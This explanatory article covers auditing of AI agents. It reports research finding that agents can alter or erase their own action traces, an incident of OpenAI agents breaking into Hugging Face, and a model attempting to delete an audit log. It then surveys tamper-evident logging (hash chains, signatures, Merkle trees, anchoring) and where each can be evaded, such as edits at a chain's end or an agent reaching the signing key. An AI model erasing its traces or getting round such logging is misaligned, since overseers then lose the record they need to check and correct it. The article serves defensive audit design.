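# AI agents that can erase their action traces, and what this means for auditing

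## What an agent's trace is, and what the Tübingen researchers found

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools, such as a command line, a file system or a web browser. While it works, the software around it records, in order, the instructions, each use of a tool and its result, and the messages the model wrote. Engineers call this record a trace. Auditing an agent means reconstructing, after the fact, what it did, whether it kept the rules and who was responsible. An auditor usually starts from the trace, which is sometimes the only evidence available.

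In October 2026, Jeremy Qin, David Schmotz and colleagues at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute reported that ten leading AI agents can alter, delete or obscure the traces of their multi-step actions. Only their headline finding appears here. How much it should worry an auditor depends on how traces are created, where they are stored and what other evidence exists.

### From model output to tool call

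A language model on its own only produces text. To make it an agent, a developer gives it a list of tools and describes the inputs each one takes. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that contains an identifier, the tool's name and the input, according to *Handle tool calls* from the AI company Anthropic. An ordinary program then reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result to the model under the same identifier. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*. The model then processes everything so far and produces either another tool call or a final answer.

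The program that runs this loop is called a harness, or scaffold. By the description in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, a model with tools and a loop is an agent only if it can also plan a task and carry it out on its own.

The model proposes actions, and the harness carries them out. The harness usually writes the trace too, so the model doesn't write it directly. But an agent with a command line can do many things, including change files. If the harness keeps the trace on a machine where the agent's tools can write, only the access settings prevent the agent from changing or erasing the record that auditors need.

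The harness also does not record every operation directly. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the customer's application typically receives a report of what ran and what it returned only after the work is done. A single run's trace can therefore mix operations that the customer's software carried out with operations that Anthropic reported to it.

### One run in five steps

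Suppose a company that organises bicycle tours uses an agent for its customer mail. An employee tells it to write to the customer of booking 4471 about the refund for Saturday's cancelled tour. Company rules require a manager to approve any email that promises money. A full trace of the run would hold these five entries:

| Step | Tool call and arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | `read_file`, with the location of the refund policy | The text of the policy: a full refund if the company cancels |
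| Query a database | `query_database`, with booking number 4471 | The customer's name and address, a payment of €140, the reason for the cancellation |
| Draft an email | `save_draft`, with recipient, subject and full text | Draft number 12 |
| Get approval | `request_approval`, with draft number 12 | "Approved", the manager's name, 10:42 |
| Send the email | `send_email`, with draft number 12 | The mail server's acceptance and a message number |

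Each entry also records the call's identifier, its start and end times, and whether it completed or failed, with any error. The trace also includes the employee's instruction, the model's messages between calls, and its final report that it has written to the customer. A trace laid out for a person to read, often with the model's written reasoning, is called a transcript.

The term "trace" has no settled definition. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "transcript" and "trace" as the same thing. hamel.dev's *What is a trace?* (2025) defines a trace as everything from a user's first query to the final response, but adds that vendors of monitoring tools draw the boundaries differently.

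Real traces get long quickly. *Tracing*, OpenAI's guide for developers, describes a recorded session in which one agent hands parts of its task to two others. The work took 97 seconds and produced a trace with 11 model responses and 10 tool calls. OpenAI assembles such a trace after the agent finishes a cycle of work and shows it on its own dashboard. Customers can export a copy if their organisation has switched exports on.

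One tool call normally leaves several records. In an example from OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples*, a user asks about the weather in Paris. With full recording on, the request for a forecast appears in the output of the model's first response. The harness can add its own entry for running the tool. The request then appears again, with the answer "rainy, 57°F", in the input to the model's second response. These records share an identifier, so an auditor can compare them and spot a careless change to one. However, they are often kept in the same store, and their agreement is little evidence against tampering by anyone who can write to all of it.

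Companies may also keep less than the table above shows. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, recording the arguments and results of a tool call is optional. By default, software following the conventions should not record instructions, user messages or model outputs, because they take up space and often contain sensitive data. With those settings, the last entry in the bicycle company's trace would show only a tool name, an identifier, a time and no error. It would not show who received the email or what it promised. By contrast, AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, records inputs and outputs unless someone turns this off. Two companies could therefore run the same agent and have very different evidence, without either having made a decision about audits.

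### Who reads traces

Developers read traces to find faults. A failed step in OpenAI's dashboard can include the details of the error, and the timeline shows which step delayed the others. For this purpose, a gap in the record is a nuisance, and nobody has much reason to suspect forgery.

Companies checking compliance need more than the trace of a run. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chat assistant steers a customer towards a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later call unsuitable. The compliance team wants to know which version of the model was serving customers that day, which standing instructions and settings were active, and who had approved the deployment. Some of this may be in the trace of the conversation, but much of it belongs to the history of the system, which in many firms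 is scattered across configuration files, engineering tools and email threads. The trace is one part of what Ojewale and colleagues call an audit trail.

Investigators turn to traces after something has gone wrong, as they did when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The harm can also be less dramatic. In a second scenario from Ojewale and colleagues, a hospital's patient safety office notices that follow-up on abnormal test results is repeatedly late, often where a doctor used an AI assistant to draft the visit note. Months later, the office must work out what the assistant suggested and how often doctors accepted its text with few edits. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) propose five conditions that an audit must meet. They start with the example of an agent that emails information it should not have disclosed. They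 argue that in most agent systems now in use, nobody could establish with confidence what happened, whether the system complied with policy and who was responsible.

Evaluators, the people who score agents on tests, use transcripts to check the scores. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench test. A researcher then found that the automatic grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others were impossible to reproduce exactly. With the errors fixed and a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic does not trust a score until someone has read some of the transcripts. This practice assumes that the transcripts are accurate, and an evaluator who reads an altered one may become more confident in a wrong score.

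### What "can" establishes

The Tübingen researchers' headline claim is about agents' ability to interfere with their traces. It doesn't cover how often agents do so in ordinary use, and ability and frequency can differ greatly.

Anthropic's guide to testing agents separates two measures that show why. One is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in a given number of tries, the other the chance that it succeeds every time. An agent that manages a task in 75% of attempts will manage it three times out of three only about 42% of the time, but at least once in three about 98% of the time. Now take a rare behaviour. If an agent altered its trace in one run out of a hundred, a tester who made a hundred independent runs would have a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and could then truthfully report that the agent can do it. A user watching a single run would have a 1% chance. (These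 rates are invented for the arithmetic.)

Tests also present different situations from those in daily work. Anthropic points out that a test that does not match real patterns of use can create false confidence. A test can also overstate the risk if it puts an agent under pressures that few users would create. The standard remedy is to monitor systems in real use, but monitoring mostly relies on reading traces. If an agent cleans up its trace well, the run will count as clean, so the observed frequency of interference could be low because interference is rare or because it goes undetected. Telling these apart requires a second source of evidence.

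An agent's ability to erase its trace also depends on both the model and the harness, which are tested together. The same model may lose the ability in a harness that gives it no way to reach the stored trace. The finding therefore does not prove that traces in general are worthless, but it does show that an unremarkable trace is not enough to establish that the run was unremarkable.

Security engineers have long made the same point about people. The US standards agency NIST, in text that appears in CSF Tools' *Protection of Audit Information*, says that people with privileged access to a system who are also the subject of its audits may block the auditing or modify the records. One of NIST's countermeasures, listed in Open Security Architecture's catalogue, is to store audit records on a physically separate system. Both the warning and the countermeasure apply fairly easily to agents.

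A changed trace matters most where no other record survives. In the bicycle company's case, deleting the last entry would hide little, because the mail server keeps its own log and the customer has the email. The manager may remember the approval, and the database may or may not log queries. For the first step, there is perhaps no second record. In that case, if the trace no longer shows the text that the agent read, nobody can establish whether it worked from the current refund policy or an old one. The model's written reasoning may have no second record either. Cases where the trace is the only record are common. Nian and colleagues note that people routinely copy agents' output into reports, emails and other systems that strip away the details of how it was produced, and that where several firms run parts of a system, each may hold only a piece of the trace.

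### Four questions about any record

Whether an auditor can trust a trace depends on whether the record is complete, whether it is unchanged since it was written, whether it was true when written, and whether someone other than the agent holds it. A record can fail any one of these four tests while passing the other three, and each failure needs a different remedy. Government security catalogues already treat some of these separately. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, for instance, lists the content of audit records and their protection as separate controls.

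The bicycle company's trace is incomplete if the agent gets its approval through a chat program that the harness does not log, even if an outside firm stores the trace, nobody has altered it, and every entry is accurate. An auditor who wants to know whether a manager approved the refund will find no record of it, and cannot tell whether the manager never approved it or the approval was not recorded.

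Giving an agent's trace to an outside firm protects it from the agent, but someone at the firm can still alter it later, even if it was complete and accurate when it arrived. For example, an employee could change the time of an approval from 10:42 to 10:12, so that it appears to come before an email that went out at 10:30.

A trace can be false when it is written, and protecting it from later changes doesn't fix that. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends its run by saying it has booked a flight, when what counts is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. The agent could be wrong without lying, for example if a faulty booking tool returned "confirmed" and the agent passed this on. The trace would then be complete and unaltered but still false, and the error could be found only by checking the database.

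Finally, suppose a trace is complete, unchanged and true, but its only copy is in a folder that the agent's tools can write to. The auditor cannot base a verdict on it, because they cannot tell it from a trace the agent has altered. Moving the trace to the provider's dashboard would solve this problem for the bicycle company, but not fully for an investigator asking whether the provider's model misbehaved, because the provider has a stake in the answer.

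## What makes an agent auditable: a proposal with five conditions

An auditor with a trustworthy trace still has to use it to reach a verdict. In the position paper *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues try to list everything this takes. The paper argues for a way of designing and judging agents, with some supporting measurements, and offers no new algorithm.

The proposal distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and it means that someone can determine whether a system complied with a policy and who is responsible if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces, keeps and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is the process of reconstructing what the system did. A firm can therefore audit an agent that is not auditable, but the audit will be inconclusive.

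### The five parts of a verdict

In the main example used by Nian and colleagues, a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. A day later, the recipient points out that the email contained information that should have stayed inside the company. They write a defensible verdict on that email as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c is its context, ν is either "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy, r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is the protection on the record. Each part depends on one of the five conditions.

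| Part | Condition | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| s, the action | Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record; share of the necessary fields that survive for each |
| c, the context | Lifecycle coverage | Share of the run's phases that the record shows; total length of the missing phases |
| ν, the ruling | Policy checkability | Share of rules that an auditor can decide from the record; delay between a violation and the moment the record reveals it |
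| r, the responsible party | Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of the recovered chain |
| σ, the protection | Evidence integrity | Level of protection, from 0 to 3; time needed to verify the record |

If the log shows that the agent sent an email at 15:40, but not the recipient or the text, nobody can establish that this was the email with the disclosure. Actions therefore have two measures, the share of actions logged and the share of fields recorded. A log with one bare entry per tool call would score 100% on the first and close to zero on the second.

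Lifecycle coverage concerns whether the log records phases such as retries, approvals and handoffs. In a fuller version of the example, a policy check blocks the agent's first email. The agent rewords it and tries again, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log holds only the database query and the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the email was routine or reworded to get past a block. Nian and colleagues also measure the length of the gaps in the log, because a run with nine of its ten phases recorded could be missing one step or a thousand.

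Now suppose the log is complete and company policy forbids sending confidential data outside the firm. If the log doesn't mark which customer data are confidential, an auditor can read the whole email and still be unable to tell whether it broke the policy.

Responsibility gets harder to trace when agents delegate. The employee's agent may have passed the task to a second agent, which picked another firm's add-on during the task. If the log identifies only the second agent, the auditor knows which program sent the email, but not who started the task or which add-on supplied the data.

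Finally, a log could meet all four conditions but sit in a database that several people can edit. Someone could have added the approval after the complaint arrived, so the company could not defend the verdict, even though it would look complete.

Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if seven of the scores reach set thresholds: both scores for actions, both for phases, and one for each remaining condition. The other three scores describe how fast or thorough an audit is, not whether one is possible. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set the thresholds. A run is therefore auditable only for a particular set of rules and to a particular standard, so a hospital and a bicycle-tour company could reasonably disagree about whether the same software is auditable.

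These scores are hard to compute for real incidents because the share of relevant actions on record depends on how many relevant actions took place. Researchers know that number in a staged test, but an auditor investigating a real incident often knows only what is in the record. When an agent removes an action from its trace, the auditor's count leaves it out too. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem for phases. Their measure alone cannot distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded, and they suggest that systems may have to mark the start and end of every phase explicitly.

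### How one missing field can block a ruling

The proposal covers only rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval from the user". Checking a record against such a rule returns comply, violate, or undecidable (written ⊥). Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable from a record if a field needed to decide it is missing from the entries for every step that could have supplied it.

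The proof takes one line because they define a rule as decidable only if the entries together contain every required field. They say the result is not deep, but its practical consequence is easy to overlook. The bicycle company, for example, has a rule that a manager must approve any email that promises money before it goes out. Over a season the agent sends 10,000 emails, and the log keeps the recipient, full text, sending time and thirty other details of each, but has no field for approvals. Compliance is therefore undecidable for every email that promises money, and logging another 10,000 emails in the same format would not help. Two fields on the approval step, for the manager's name and the time, would have made it decidable.

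The formal definition is a little too strict. Suppose the rule requires that a manager approve the refund email and that it go to the customer named in the booking. If the log has no approval field but shows that the email went to a stranger, the company broke the rule whether or not a manager approved it. The definition still makes the whole rule undecidable, unless the company splits it into two. In practice, an auditor can't confirm compliance when a field is missing, but can sometimes still establish a violation.

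*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026), a later paper from the same research group, builds this asymmetry into its method. The method covers claims about many actions rather than single ones, such as a firm's statement that a person approves every external email its agent sends. One authenticated email without an approval contradicts the claim, even if the records of other emails are gone, as long as the log that should hold the approval is complete for the period. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that the records capture every such email and that a person approved each one. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. The firm must also fix the policy version, the period, the records, who or what writes them, and the decision rule before anyone looks at the evidence, which rules out claims as vague as "our agent is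 safe."

Nian and colleagues restrict their framework to machine-checkable rules, but whether an email disclosed something it should not have, as in their opening example, is often a question of meaning. They list "the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer" among the rules that the framework cannot yet decide. The framework can decide the opening example only if the company has labelled its data in advance or has expressed its concern about disclosure as a rule about recipients and approvals.

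### Evidence from before, during and after a run

Developers can support audits at three points. Before deployment, they can inspect the code, but they cannot know what the agent will do. While the agent runs, a program placed between it and its tools can check and record each call that passes through. Afterwards, an auditor can work only with the evidence that survives. Nian and colleagues offer one set of measurements for each point, all from tools that members of the group built.

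*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes the scanner that the proposal uses for inspection before deployment. The scanner reads mainly Python code and configuration files without running them, and searches for problems such as exposed passwords or tools that pass a model's output straight to a dangerous operation. On six prominent open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, it produced 617 security findings. It classed 269 of them as critical, and 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

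Nian and colleagues present these findings as a proxy for auditability rather than a measure of it. They reason that a system that fails basic security checks is unlikely to leave trustworthy evidence. This is plausible for some flaws, since an agent that can run arbitrary commands may be able to access its own log. But a tool that accepts dangerous input can still log it accurately, and a tool can be secure without logging anything.

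The count of 617 findings also needs care, because it may include many false positives. Zhang and colleagues report that the scanner found 40 of the 42 known vulnerabilities in a benchmark and raised six false alarms. On OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, a later version produced 680 findings, and automated triage classed 615 of them as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide privileges. Nian and colleagues report no such triage for the 617, but they do report that 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, so 134 is probably the safer number to use.

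The group built Aegis for protection during a run. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) explain in *AEGIS* that it intercepts each tool call, extracts the text from its arguments, compares that text with 22 patterns of known attacks and applies the company's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed record of the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds and 99% of delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds, while a model commonly takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set its developers put together and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls.

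Nian and colleagues put the delay from interception with tamper-evident records at 8.3 milliseconds. Yuan and colleagues list text extraction, the round trip to the server, classification and the policy check as part of the timing, but not signing or storing the record. A signature of this kind normally takes well under a millisecond, so the omission probably changes little. A local test also leaves out network distance, and the median does not reflect the wait for a human reviewer, which may last up to five minutes. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to argue that recording every call would slow agents down noticeably.

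The more serious limit is that calls bypassing the Aegis client library leave no entry, and the developers say they do not defend against this. The records also identify the chain of people and agents behind a call less reliably than they identify the program that made it.

The third experiment, in *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026), considers a case where no log survives: several agents wrote a text, and someone copied it into a report without noting which agent wrote which part. The method has to be in place before the agents write. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words, and an auditor who holds all the keys can test each stretch of text for each agent's statistical pattern. With four to six agents working in different arrangements, the method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right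 agent. Two ordinary language models given only the text stayed below 33%.

The position paper also reports 21.51% to 24.45% "agent-level attribution" once names are gone, but this is not directly comparable with the higher figure above because it comes from a different task and dataset. In this task, a model read the transcript of a failed run and had to name the agent responsible. With intact transcripts, it was right in 35% to 54% of cases, depending on how it worked through the transcript. When the researchers removed the agents' names, accuracy fell to between 0 and 4.17%. It rose to 21.51% to 24.45% when their method restored the names as well as it could. Recovery therefore brought back roughly half of the model's accuracy with intact transcripts, and even with those it often blamed the wrong agent. The evaluator was Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, a small and old model by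 late 2026, and a current one might do considerably better.

None of this helps much against an agent that tampers with evidence. Nian, Cao and colleagues assume that agents are honest and apply their keys, and do not address suppression or forgery of the signal. Replacing 10% of the segments with unmarked text lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. Nian and colleagues also state that no analysis can restore a field that left no trace anywhere, and that signing a record proves nothing about what happened to it before it was signed.

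The group acknowledges that it tested the three tools separately. It has not yet measured all five conditions on one deployed system and carried an audit through to a verdict. In the meantime, it proposes an Auditability Card, a short disclosure to accompany any agent, framework or benchmark. It states which actions the system records, which phases the record covers, which policies a machine can check, how much of the chain of responsibility is available, what protects the record, and what happens if the logs are missing. The sample card for Aegis has strong entries on actions and protection, a partial one on delegation, and "no built-in recovery" on missing logs. Because a card is the developer's own statement, an auditor would still have to verify it.

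### Objections to building for audits

Nian and colleagues argue that a monitoring dashboard, which many engineers would say they already have, can show every prompt and tool name and still omit approvals, data categories, the caller's identity and any protection against changes. This is a fair criticism of the tools they surveyed, but it is less persuasive as a distinction in principle, since a vendor could add these to a dashboard.

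Others hold that stopping harmful actions matters more than reconstructing them later. Nian and colleagues agree that blocking matters a great deal, but point out that a blocked action needs an explanation, an allowed one needs a trace, and a human override needs a record of who made it. Aegis supports their point, because the program that blocks calls also writes the evidence. And somebody will later have to investigate any harmful action that gets past the block.

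A third position is that audits will matter less as alignment improves and developers get better at making models act as intended. The reply is that many failures have other causes, such as changes in outside services, updates to add-ons, human approvals and unexpected combinations of agents, and that even a perfectly aligned model would be unauditable in a system that records little. That seems right, but alignment and auditability are more closely connected than the reply suggests, because a much simpler log would be enough if developers could rely on an agent never to interfere with its trace.

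Nian and colleagues answer the objection about cost and privacy least completely. Full traces of customer mail contain personal data, and data-protection law pushes firms to keep less of it. They recommend selective recording, redaction, encryption and storing hashes (short fingerprints of the data) in place of text, but concede that they have not established which of these preserve enough detail for an audit. By their own proposition, redacting a single field can make a whole class of rules undecidable, so a company would have to decide which rules it wants to check before it decides what to delete.

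### Whether all five conditions are necessary

Nian and colleagues argue that all five conditions are necessary because each part of the verdict requires a different one, and removing any condition leaves the verdict incomplete or untrustworthy. This is true, but largely because they chose which five parts the verdict has. An auditor who asks only whether the email broke a rule can get a sound answer without knowing which add-on supplied the data, so responsibility attribution is necessary for accountability as they define it, but not for every audit worth doing. Lifecycle coverage is also needed only where the rule or the question depends on context.

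They also argue that any proposed sixth condition will either reduce to one of the five or turn out to be a constraint on design, as privacy is, though they admit they have no formal proof. A good candidate for a sixth is that each entry be true when it is written. The fidelity measure counts whether a field is present, not whether its content is correct, so an entry with the wrong recipient scores as well as one with the right recipient. Their formal model treats every entry as a partial observation of steps that took place, so it cannot represent an entry about a step that never happened. Fidelity could be redefined to include accuracy, but measuring it would then require a source outside the log.

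Zhao and colleagues partly close this gap by borrowing financial auditing's distinction between occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (every event is on record), and by asking who wrote each record. In a constructed teaching example, an agent's log records that a user clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat interface to send an email to a press address. The firm's mail gateway logged the delivery, but the firm's authorization server, a separate system that issues permissions, has no approval for it. The agent's log entry may be accurate, but the click is not the approval that the policy requires, so the firm's claim fails.

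### Whether integrity comes first

Nian and colleagues argue that evidence integrity is the foundation of the five conditions, because without it nobody can trust the other four. They grade evidence integrity on four levels.

| Level | Protection | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with write access can change entries without detection |
| 1 | Append-only | The system does not let users delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography links them |
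| 2 | Hash-chained | Each entry is linked to the one before by a hash, so a change breaks the later links |
| 3 | Signed | Digital signatures let an outsider verify entries without relying on the original system |

The case of the press email fits this claim poorly. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, which puts it at Level 3, but the auditor could reach a verdict only by comparing it with two records that the agent does not write. Unsigned logs, meanwhile, can be strong evidence. If three of them, held by three unconnected parties, agree on an email's recipient, time and attachment, a forger would have had to alter all three. An auditor does need some reason to believe that no interested party changed the evidence. Either cryptography or independent copies can provide that reason, but the four levels measure only cryptography.

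A log that no one has altered can also be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its design goals. Its guarantee covers only events that reach the recorder, and some may never reach it. The system in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) gives each tool call an identifier, so an auditor can match requests with records and notice when a request has no record.

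Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give an example from outside agent logging. A verification provider fingerprinted 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have read them only in part. In 74 of the 82, reading had stopped at exactly the program's size limit. The fingerprints were correct, and the provider could have signed them, but they were evidence only about the beginning of a page. Ghanem and Al-Bander would therefore attach a statement of scope to every important record, covering whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what it left out.

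They also grade evidence by who could have altered it without detection. The lowest grade is the agent's own account. Above it come logs that the agent cannot change but its provider can, then records that an outside witness protects from later changes, and at the top records that even the system's operator could not have fabricated. This scale suits trace-erasing agents better than the four levels do, because a signature can belong almost anywhere on it. *NovaFabric* (2026), another design for tamper-evident records, makes explicit that whoever holds the signing key can produce a validly signed record. If an agent's tools can reach the key, Level 3 offers no protection against that agent. Signing each entry separately also does not reveal that someone has removed an entry, unless the entries are numbered or linked.

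*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) adopts a framework close to the five conditions but emphasizes a certificate that the system issues when it decides on each action, rather than a record assembled afterwards. Issuing the certificate early leaves less time for tampering. Its reliability still depends on the program that issues it, so an auditor who reads "Level 3" on an Auditability Card would also need to ask who holds the signing key and whether the agent can access it.

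## How a log can show that it has been changed

No software can stop someone with full control of a machine from changing the files on it. But engineers can make a log tamper-evident, which means that a later change leaves a detectable mismatch. Most designs start from a hash function, which computes a short value, called a hash, from data of any length. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces a 256-bit hash. The same data always give the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

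### A chain of four entries

In a hash chain, every log entry stores the hash of the entry before it. The table shows four entries from the bicycle company's log, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent looks up booking 4471, payment €140 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent saves draft 12, which promises €140 | 7c1e | b90a |
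| 3 | Manager approves draft 12 | b90a | 3f52 |
| 4 | Agent sends draft 12 | 3f52 | e6d8 |

The logging program computes each hash from the entry's content and the previous hash. If an employee later changes the amount in entry 2 to €40, the hash of that entry might become 15c7, but entry 3 still stores the old hash, b90a. When an auditor recomputes the chain from the start, the new hash feeds into the later ones, so the hashes of entries 3 and 4 also differ from the originals. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 breaks the chain too. According to *NovaFabric*, the method comes from the cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who linked the timestamps of digital documents this way around 1990.

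To hide the change, the employee must recompute every hash from entry 2 to the end. This is quick because SHA-256 is public and needs no password. A plain chain therefore catches disk faults, careless edits and people who can alter one entry but not the rest. *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening the work of AI agents that write genomes, acknowledges that its own log has this limit, because one administrator controls both the log and the program that verifies it, and could rewrite the log from any point.

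Changes at the end of a chain are also hard to detect. In a test for *Agent Flight Recorder*, researchers tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions. The chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last entry, because no later entry held its hash. Entries can also be cut from the end without breaking the chain. The first three entries in the table form a valid chain, so an auditor who receives only those three cannot tell that the agent sent an email. *BioFirewall* addresses this by storing the number of entries and the latest hash separately from the log.

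### Keys and signatures

A secret key makes the chain harder to recompute. *KYA*, a governance system for AI agents (Quadri, 2026), computes the hash of entry *i* as *hᵢ* = *H_K*(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *eᵢ*), where *eᵢ* is the entry, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and *H_K* is a hash function that also takes a secret key *K*. Someone who can write to the database but doesn't have *K* cannot produce valid hashes for a rewritten log.

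But anyone who checks such a chain needs the same key, and could use it to forge entries. In KYA the operator holds the key, so an outsider has to trust the operator. With digital signatures, the log's writer signs with a private key and publishes a second key that can only check signatures. An auditor can then verify the log but not forge it, though whoever holds the private key can still sign a false version.

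Keys can also be stolen. In the late 1990s, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey designed a scheme in which the logging machine computes a new key after each entry and destroys the old one. An intruder who takes over the machine finds no keys for earlier entries, while a trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key and can recompute all the others. The intruder can still write false entries from then on. KYA cites this work but uses a single key for each chain, so someone who stole that key could rewrite old entries as well as new ones. Quadri lists the use of a single key as a limitation.

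KYA keeps a separate chain for every run of every agent, so that many agents can write at once without two of them adding different entries after the same predecessor. But because no chain depends on another, the remaining chains still pass verification if someone deletes a whole run. An auditor would need a separate list of runs to notice the deletion.

### Proving one entry among a million

To show an outsider that one approval connects to the latest hash of a long chain, the company would have to hand over the records that follow it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The program hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the results until only one hash remains, called the root, which changes if any entry changes.

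Suppose an auditor wants to check entry 3 in the table, the manager's approval. The company supplies the entry, the hash of entry 4, and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with the hash of entry 4, combines that with the hash for entries 1 and 2, and compares the result with the root. For a log of four entries, the company must supply two hashes, plus one more each time the log doubles in size. A log of a million entries is about 20 doublings from a single entry, so proving that it contains a given entry takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) states that, in general, the size of the proof grows with the logarithm of the number of entries.

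In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach built a tree of this kind for a log whose keeper nobody trusts. Auditors can ask the keeper to prove that a particular entry is still there and that today's log is consistent with the log they saw earlier. An auditor who kept yesterday's root can therefore check that nobody has since removed or reordered yesterday's entries, without downloading them. Crosby and Wallach measured speeds of more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits a second. *Right to History* (2026) reports that a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof.

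The largest use so far is Certificate Transparency, which dates from 2013. Browsers rely on certificates to confirm a website's identity. Certificate Transparency records these certificates in public Merkle-tree logs, so a website's owner can spot any issued without permission. It now covers billions of certificates.

### Anchoring

Both proofs need a root that the auditor can trust. If the bicycle company stores the log and the root together, it can replace both. Anchoring means depositing the latest hash or root with an outside party at regular intervals. A SHA-256 root is 32 bytes long, and the entries cannot be read from it. If the company later rewrites its log, the new root will not match the deposited one.

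Anchoring also catches an operator who shows different logs to different auditors. Each version is valid by itself, so neither a chain nor a tree can expose the fraud. *Agent Flight Recorder* tested forked logs of this kind, which share a beginning and then diverge. The verifier detected none of them until anchoring was added, when it detected the fork at all ten positions tested.

An intruder can still rewrite events logged since the last anchor without being detected. With one event per second and an anchor every 100 events, the intruder has up to 100 seconds to do this. An operator who expects trouble could also delay the next anchor, so someone has to check that anchors arrive on schedule.

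### Four designs for AI systems

Four designs from 2026 apply these methods to AI. Ojewale and colleagues log a language model's history from its training data to its deployment, including approvals. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that allows or blocks each tool call and logs the decision. *Agent Flight Recorder* combines the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval and the effects in one record. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes a recorder, like an aircraft's black box, that anchors selected events to a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together.

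| Design | Who writes the log | Who holds the keys | What goes to an outside party | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues, January | Small add-ons in the company's training and serving software, and staff who enter approvals | No keys in the prototype; signatures optional | Nothing in the prototype; anchoring optional | None of speed or detection |
| Kodathala, July | A gateway on a separate machine | The gateway; each user also has a key for signing messages | Nothing by default; operators can export the latest hash | At most 0.03 ms per decision |
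| *Agent Flight Recorder*, September | A local recorder that intercepts tool calls | The operator | A root for every 100 events, on a public blockchain | 47.6 µs and 512 bytes per event; $2.30 per 100,000 events |
| Brömme, September | A recorder outside the agents' environment | Left open; suggestions include keys in secure hardware and divided duties | Hashes of important events, or roots for batches | None |

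Ojewale and colleagues' prototype keeps a hash chain without keys in an ordinary text file, so anyone who can write to the file can recompute the hashes or drop the last entries. Their claim that auditors can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log is therefore too strong for the prototype. With the signatures and outside anchoring that they list as options, auditors could detect much of this tampering. They also suggest that firms that cannot share raw logs exchange signed references to entries. A bank could then check that its supplier's evaluation record existed and had not changed, without reading it.

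The 0.03 milliseconds in Kodathala is how long the gateway takes to decide on a call, so it is weak evidence of how well the log resists tampering. The software passes all 58 of its automated tests, which include edits and deletions in the chain, but Kodathala reports no detection rate across many kinds of attack. In a separate live test, a model attempted four dangerous actions, including deleting the audit log, and the gateway blocked all four.

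The protection in *Agent Flight Recorder* adds about 27 microseconds per event. The abstract gives the added delay as 48 microseconds, but that includes the 20.3 microseconds that plain logging already took. Storage rises from 272 to 512 bytes per event, so 100,000 events take up about 51 megabytes. One event in a hundred takes around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder then builds the tree and signs the anchor. These figures come from simulated workloads. On five real runs of a coding agent, with 38 events in all, the full system added about 14 microseconds per event. As with Aegis, users would hardly notice the delay.

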